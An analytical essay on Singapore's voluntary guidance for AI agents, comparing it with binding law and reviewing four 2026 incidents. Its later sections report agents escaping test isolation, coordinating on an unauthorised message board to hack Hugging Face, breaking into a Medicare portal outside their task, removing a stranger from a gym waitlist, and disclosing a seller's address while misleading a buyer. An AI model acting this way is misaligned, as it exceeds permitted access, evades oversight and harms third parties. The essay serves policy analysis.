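Scholars call it the *pacing problem* when a technology affects society faster than governments can write laws to protect people. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thinks soft law is the best practical answer. Singapore's government relies on a similar argument when it issues guidance on AI agents before legislating, so it matters how quickly it can produce that guidance.

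AI would be hard to legislate for even if it changed slowly. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI crosses industries and agency boundaries, and that no existing agency covers many of its risks. A government may have to decide who would enforce a rule before writing it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls that some people insisted on binding law for nanotechnology 15 years earlier. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology in 2021.

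An agency can issue soft law sooner than binding law, change it easily and drop it if it fails. But Marchant does not think speed is enough. He and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. The more effective programmes had some credible form of indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate. For example, no law requires scientists to follow the agreed standards for stem cell research, but leading journals publish their work only if they show that they did.

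IMDA's Agentic Framework has some legitimacy, at least among the companies that helped to revise it. Outside finance, though, nobody has a role like that of the journals. A retailer can ignore the framework and still sell its products, so Marchant would probably count it among the two-thirds. Marchant also warns that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. An agent that asks permission before every message is less convenient, so customers may prefer a less careful one.

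### Publishing, adoption and effect

Guidance can keep pace in three ways. *Publishing pace* is how soon advice comes out after a new product or risk appears. *Adoption pace* is how soon deployers change what they do in response. *Effect on harm* is whether agents harm fewer people than they would have without the advice.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) controls how quickly it publishes guidance, but not how quickly companies adopt it. Publication speed is easier to measure because documents are dated, while there is no comparable measure of how long companies take to adopt the advice. A government that publishes quickly may therefore get credit for quick adoption as well.

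The effect of guidance on harm is even harder to measure, because a count of incidents is misleading when the number of agents is growing. Suppose 10,000 agents cause 100 incidents in one year and 40,000 agents cause 200 the next. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Even the lower rate would not show that guidance was responsible, since the underlying models may have improved.

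### How long the guidance took

The table gives the time between some events and the official responses to them.

| Starting point | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the Agentic Framework, 22 January 2026 | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 | 118 |
| Announcement that a testing guide was in preparation, 22 January 2026 | Agentic Starter Kit, 14 October 2026 | 265 |
| First release of OpenClaw, 24 November 2025 | Hong Kong privacy regulator's warning, 16 March 2026 | 112 |
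| First release of OpenClaw, 24 November 2025 | IMDA's case study, 14 May 2026 | 171 |
| First release of OpenClaw, 24 November 2025 | CSA's advisory, 28 May 2026 | 185 |
| Proposal for the EU AI Act, 21 April 2021 | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| Proposal for the EU AI Act, 21 April 2021 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, 2 December 2027 | 2,416 |

Singapore revised its framework in a tenth of the time the EU took to turn its proposal into law, but this comparison overstates Singapore's advantage. The EU's period begins with a draft, while Singapore's begins with a finished document, and IMDA has not said how long the first version took to write. The EU also needed the agreement of its member states and parliament, and its law created duties it can enforce.

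The EU can sometimes move faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect 250 days later, slightly less time than IMDA needed for its testing guide. But the amendment mostly postponed or eased companies' duties, which is easier to agree on than adding new ones.

Singapore has also been slow at times. MDDI announced in January that IMDA was working on guidelines for testing agents, so for 265 days companies had advice to test their agents but no dedicated guide to doing so. CSA released its draft addendum on securing agents in October 2025, and IMDA was still citing it as a draft in June 2026. Hong Kong's privacy regulator warned the public about OpenClaw 59 days before IMDA published its case study, although IMDA's advice was much more detailed. China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks in March 2026, also before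 the case study.

The lag depends partly on the starting date. OpenClaw had few users in November 2025 and took its present name only on 30 January 2026. Counted from that date, IMDA's lag was 104 days. But OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, about nine months before the first version of the Agentic Framework, so by that measure Singapore was late with general advice on agents.

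Agents and their user numbers change faster than any of these documents. According to IMDA, OpenClaw's developers had released more than 100 updates by 27 April 2026, or about two every three days. Codex had more than two million weekly users by March. In ServiceNow's survey, reported use of agents in Singapore more than doubled in a year. Meta's assistant Muse was downloaded three million times within eleven days of its release in the United States on 22 September.

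Agents' abilities have grown quickly too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that agents can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, it estimated that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. At the seven-month rate, task length would increase by a factor of about 1.5 in the 118 days between versions of the framework, and 2.4 in the 265 days before the testing guide. It would increase about fiftyfold between the EU AI Act's entry into force and the start of its high-risk requirements.

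This growth makes some guidance obsolete faster than the rest. Giving an agent only the permissions it needs was good advice in January 2026 and will probably still be good advice in 2030. Lists of products and technical standards date much faster. In version 1.5, for example, IMDA added newer protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay for online shopping by agents. Advice on human review is somewhere in between. A person can check an agent's plan for a ten-minute task fairly easily, but a plan for several days' work may be too long to check properly, even if the rule requiring approval stays the same.

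The framework kept its four dimensions through four months of rapid change. This suggests that its basic advice was sound, but it is less clear whether the framework made anyone safer.

### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents became public between July and September 2026, after IMDA had published version 1.5 and its OpenClaw case study. They give some idea of whether the guidance addressed the right people and mistakes, but the sample is small and unrepresentative, since journalists report the strangest failures and companies may never disclose others.

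| Incident | Who ran the agent | Does IMDA's guidance cover them? | Recommended control that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI, during a test | Hardly | Isolation that testers have tried to break |
| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, internally | Only if OpenAI counts as the deployer of its own internal agent | An alert when the agent tries to enter a system outside its task |
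| Removal of a stranger from a gym waitlist | An individual using OpenClaw | Yes, in the OpenClaw case study | Approval before the agent changes anything on an outside website |
| Disclosure of a seller's home address | Meta, on behalf of a consumer | Yes | Approval before the agent shares an address or agrees to a sale |

### Failures inside OpenAI

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Chee reports that the agents did this to complete their task and that OpenAI had not intended the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

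OpenAI was responsible for the model, the test and the environment. There was no customer, and nobody had yet deployed the agents in the usual sense. IMDA advises deployers to limit an agent, test it, release it gradually and monitor it, which is the order in which they normally work. Testing is meant to catch dangerous behaviour before anyone outside gets hurt. Here the test itself caused the harm, so a developer could follow IMDA's sequence and still have the same accident.

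Some of IMDA's technical advice would apply inside a developer's laboratory. The framework recommends running agents in self-contained environments with limited network access, particularly when they execute code. The OpenClaw case study adds that an agent can escape from a software *container*, a common way of separating programs, because containers share parts of the underlying operating system. It also warns that an overlooked setting may cause network isolation to fail, so users should test the restrictions. But IMDA addressed this advice to people running a personal assistant, and OpenAI very likely had access to such basic security advice.

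Developers, unlike most deployers, also need to find out whether an agent can carry out a serious cyberattack, which means giving it the tools and some freedom to try. Imitation tools, like those in the joint exercise that Singapore helped to lead, work well for tests of fraud and data leaks. But a hacking test with unrealistic targets may miss abilities that would matter in practice, and a realistic one needs much stronger isolation. Singapore's guidance contains little advice on how to balance realism against risk.

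Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. Chee reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon afterwards disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations. *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

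The Australian case began with a harmless request to an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that a different agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government released to parliament.

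A flaw in the portal let anyone run commands on its server through a public page, without a password. The agent read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information. The damage therefore seems to have been limited, but OpenAI had no right to access the server.

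Under IMDA's framework, unusual behaviour by an agent, such as entering a system or database outside its work scope, should require a person's approval. Research on medical spending requires reading published statistics, so running commands on a government server would fall outside that scope. If the failed attempt at the first institution had triggered an alert that stopped the agent, the second agency might have been spared.

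Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, and used an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

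This timeline weakens Josephine Teo's reassurance that Singapore's agencies had received no reports of such attacks. Services Australia could have said the same for 83 days after the breach. An absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred unless an agency can detect them itself or developers have to report them promptly.

The incident also involved the operator of the system that the agent entered, a party that IMDA's framework does not address. Even a deployer that restricts its own agents perfectly cannot repair another organisation's website. Elysia Tan reports that Tan Kiat How argued that Singapore's existing work on cybersecurity and data protection also protects the systems agents use. This is reasonable, since a human attacker could also have exploited the flaw in the Medicare portal, and ordinary security work could have removed it.

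### Failures in consumers' hands

The other two incidents involved products that consumers could use, which makes them a fairer test of guidance for deployers.

*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how an employee of an Australian AI company asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book a popular morning gym class. The agent used a flaw in the booking software to reserve a class months earlier than the gym allowed, and it also removed another person from a waitlist without being asked. According to Demir, the agent said it had been testing its abilities and could not put the person back.

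Responsibility is hard to assign to one party. The user gave an innocent instruction but chose to run an agent with broad access. OpenClaw's developers supplied the software, Anthropic supplied the model, and the booking company left the flaw. IMDA's main framework is for organisations, but its case study also advises individuals. The case study warned 88 days before the news reports that such agents could take "unintended actions from creative problem-solving", which describes the gym incident well.

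IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions. That could have saved the stranger's place, but it is harder to apply here than to a payment or a deleted file. Software can easily recognise a command to delete a file, whereas removing someone from a waitlist may look like any other request to a website, so a control would have to identify the request's effect. Requiring approval for every request that changes something on an outside site would be simpler, but the user would then have to approve each ordinary booking too and might stop reading the approval prompts.

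The user's job suggests that lack of general knowledge about AI was not the problem. The default settings probably matter more, because most people never change them. IMDA advised users to tighten OpenClaw's permissive settings, but it could not make the developers tighten the defaults. When version 2.0 came out on 30 August, 108 days after the case study, its sandbox was still off by default.

Meta's handling of its Muse agent is the clearest case of a company failing to follow advice that was already public. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, says a technology reviewer in Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him the address. When the buyer arrived with his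 wife and daughter, Muse told him the seller was there. The buyer waited 20 minutes and left.

The agent harmed both men. It disclosed its user's address and misled a stranger who thought he was talking to a person. Meta built the agent, offered it to the public and decided when it would ask for approval, so Meta is the developer and also comes close to IMDA's idea of a deployer. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, treats the case as a question about how much access such agents should have, but access was only part of the problem. An agent that sells a keyboard for collection will need the address at some point, but this one should have asked before sending it.

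Version 1.5 contains at least three recommendations that would have helped. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. It also warns that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale, and it advises organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an agent. One message asking the seller to approve the price, address and meeting time would probably have prevented the episode.

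Meta released Muse 125 days after version 1.5 came out. IMDA had consulted Meta on its AI Verify toolkit years before, so the company knew about Singapore's work. Meta may have judged that frequent approvals would make Muse less attractive, or its approval system may have failed. The published accounts do not show which.

### Would binding law have done better?

Critics of soft law can make a strong argument from these incidents. The relevant advice on consumer agents had been public for months but did not stop the gym agent or Muse. Publishing it in 60 days instead of 118 would have made no difference. Publishing voluntary guidance faster mainly helps organisations already inclined to be careful.

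Supporters can reply that binding law did not prevent the incidents either. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, and its government plans to introduce one in 2027, at least 196 days after the breach. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. This leaves a gap similar to the one in Singapore's framework. Older laws can also be a poor fit. OpenAI's staff may not have known what the agent was doing, which would be an obstacle under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act.

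Sometimes the law was already in place. Canada has long generally required companies to get consent before disclosing personal information. That rule covered software that discloses an address, whether or not its drafters foresaw AI agents. It did not protect the seller in time, but a regulator can investigate afterwards and demand changes. IMDA cannot do that merely because a company ignored its framework.

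The aftermath of the OpenAI incidents also shows the difference. Australian parliamentary procedure made almost 100 pages of emails and text messages public. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit may fail, but it gives OpenAI a financial reason to improve its safeguards, and a judge can order the company to produce evidence.

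Guidance might be useful in such a case, because a judge deciding whether an accident was foreseeable could look at published warnings, including advice that agents can escape from containers. IMDA's case study was about a different product, so it would be only one piece of evidence. Still, an agency can publish a warning within months, which a legislature would struggle to do, and the warning makes it harder for a company to say later that nobody could have known.

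Critics of voluntary guidance are more convincing on consumer products. Meta had the advice and the power to change Muse, so it lacked only a sufficient reason to act. Supporters have the stronger case on technical details, because a parliament could not sensibly have passed a law about OpenClaw's log folder or its downloadable skills within 171 days, and such a law would soon have been out of date.

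The Federation of American Scientists compares soft law to sandcastles, which are quick to build but do not last, and hard law to skyscrapers, which last but are expensive and inflexible. It argues against relying on either alone. For agents, this would mean leaving technical settings to guidance and putting into law a few general duties, such as obtaining consent or reporting a breach, that do not need to be revised every four months.

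### A reporting duty that covers tests

One such duty could require developers to notify any organisation whose system their agent enters without permission, including during training and tests. The EU's data protection law has a similar rule, which normally gives organisations 72 hours to notify the regulator after they become aware of a personal data breach. That rule would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal data.

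OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. Under a 72-hour rule, Services Australia would have learned of it by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. The agency could then have closed the flaw before someone with worse intentions found it. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, so it would need to be paired with an expectation that developers monitor their agents while they run. Otherwise a company could delay its duty to report by not monitoring them.

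Singapore could not easily enforce this rule against an American developer whose agent attacked an Australian website. It could require notification when an agent enters a system in Singapore, and could add the same request to its guidance immediately. IMDA would then have something simple to check. If the main developers agreed to a deadline and met it, Marchant's case for soft law would look stronger. A refusal would give the government a good reason to legislate without waiting for another incident.
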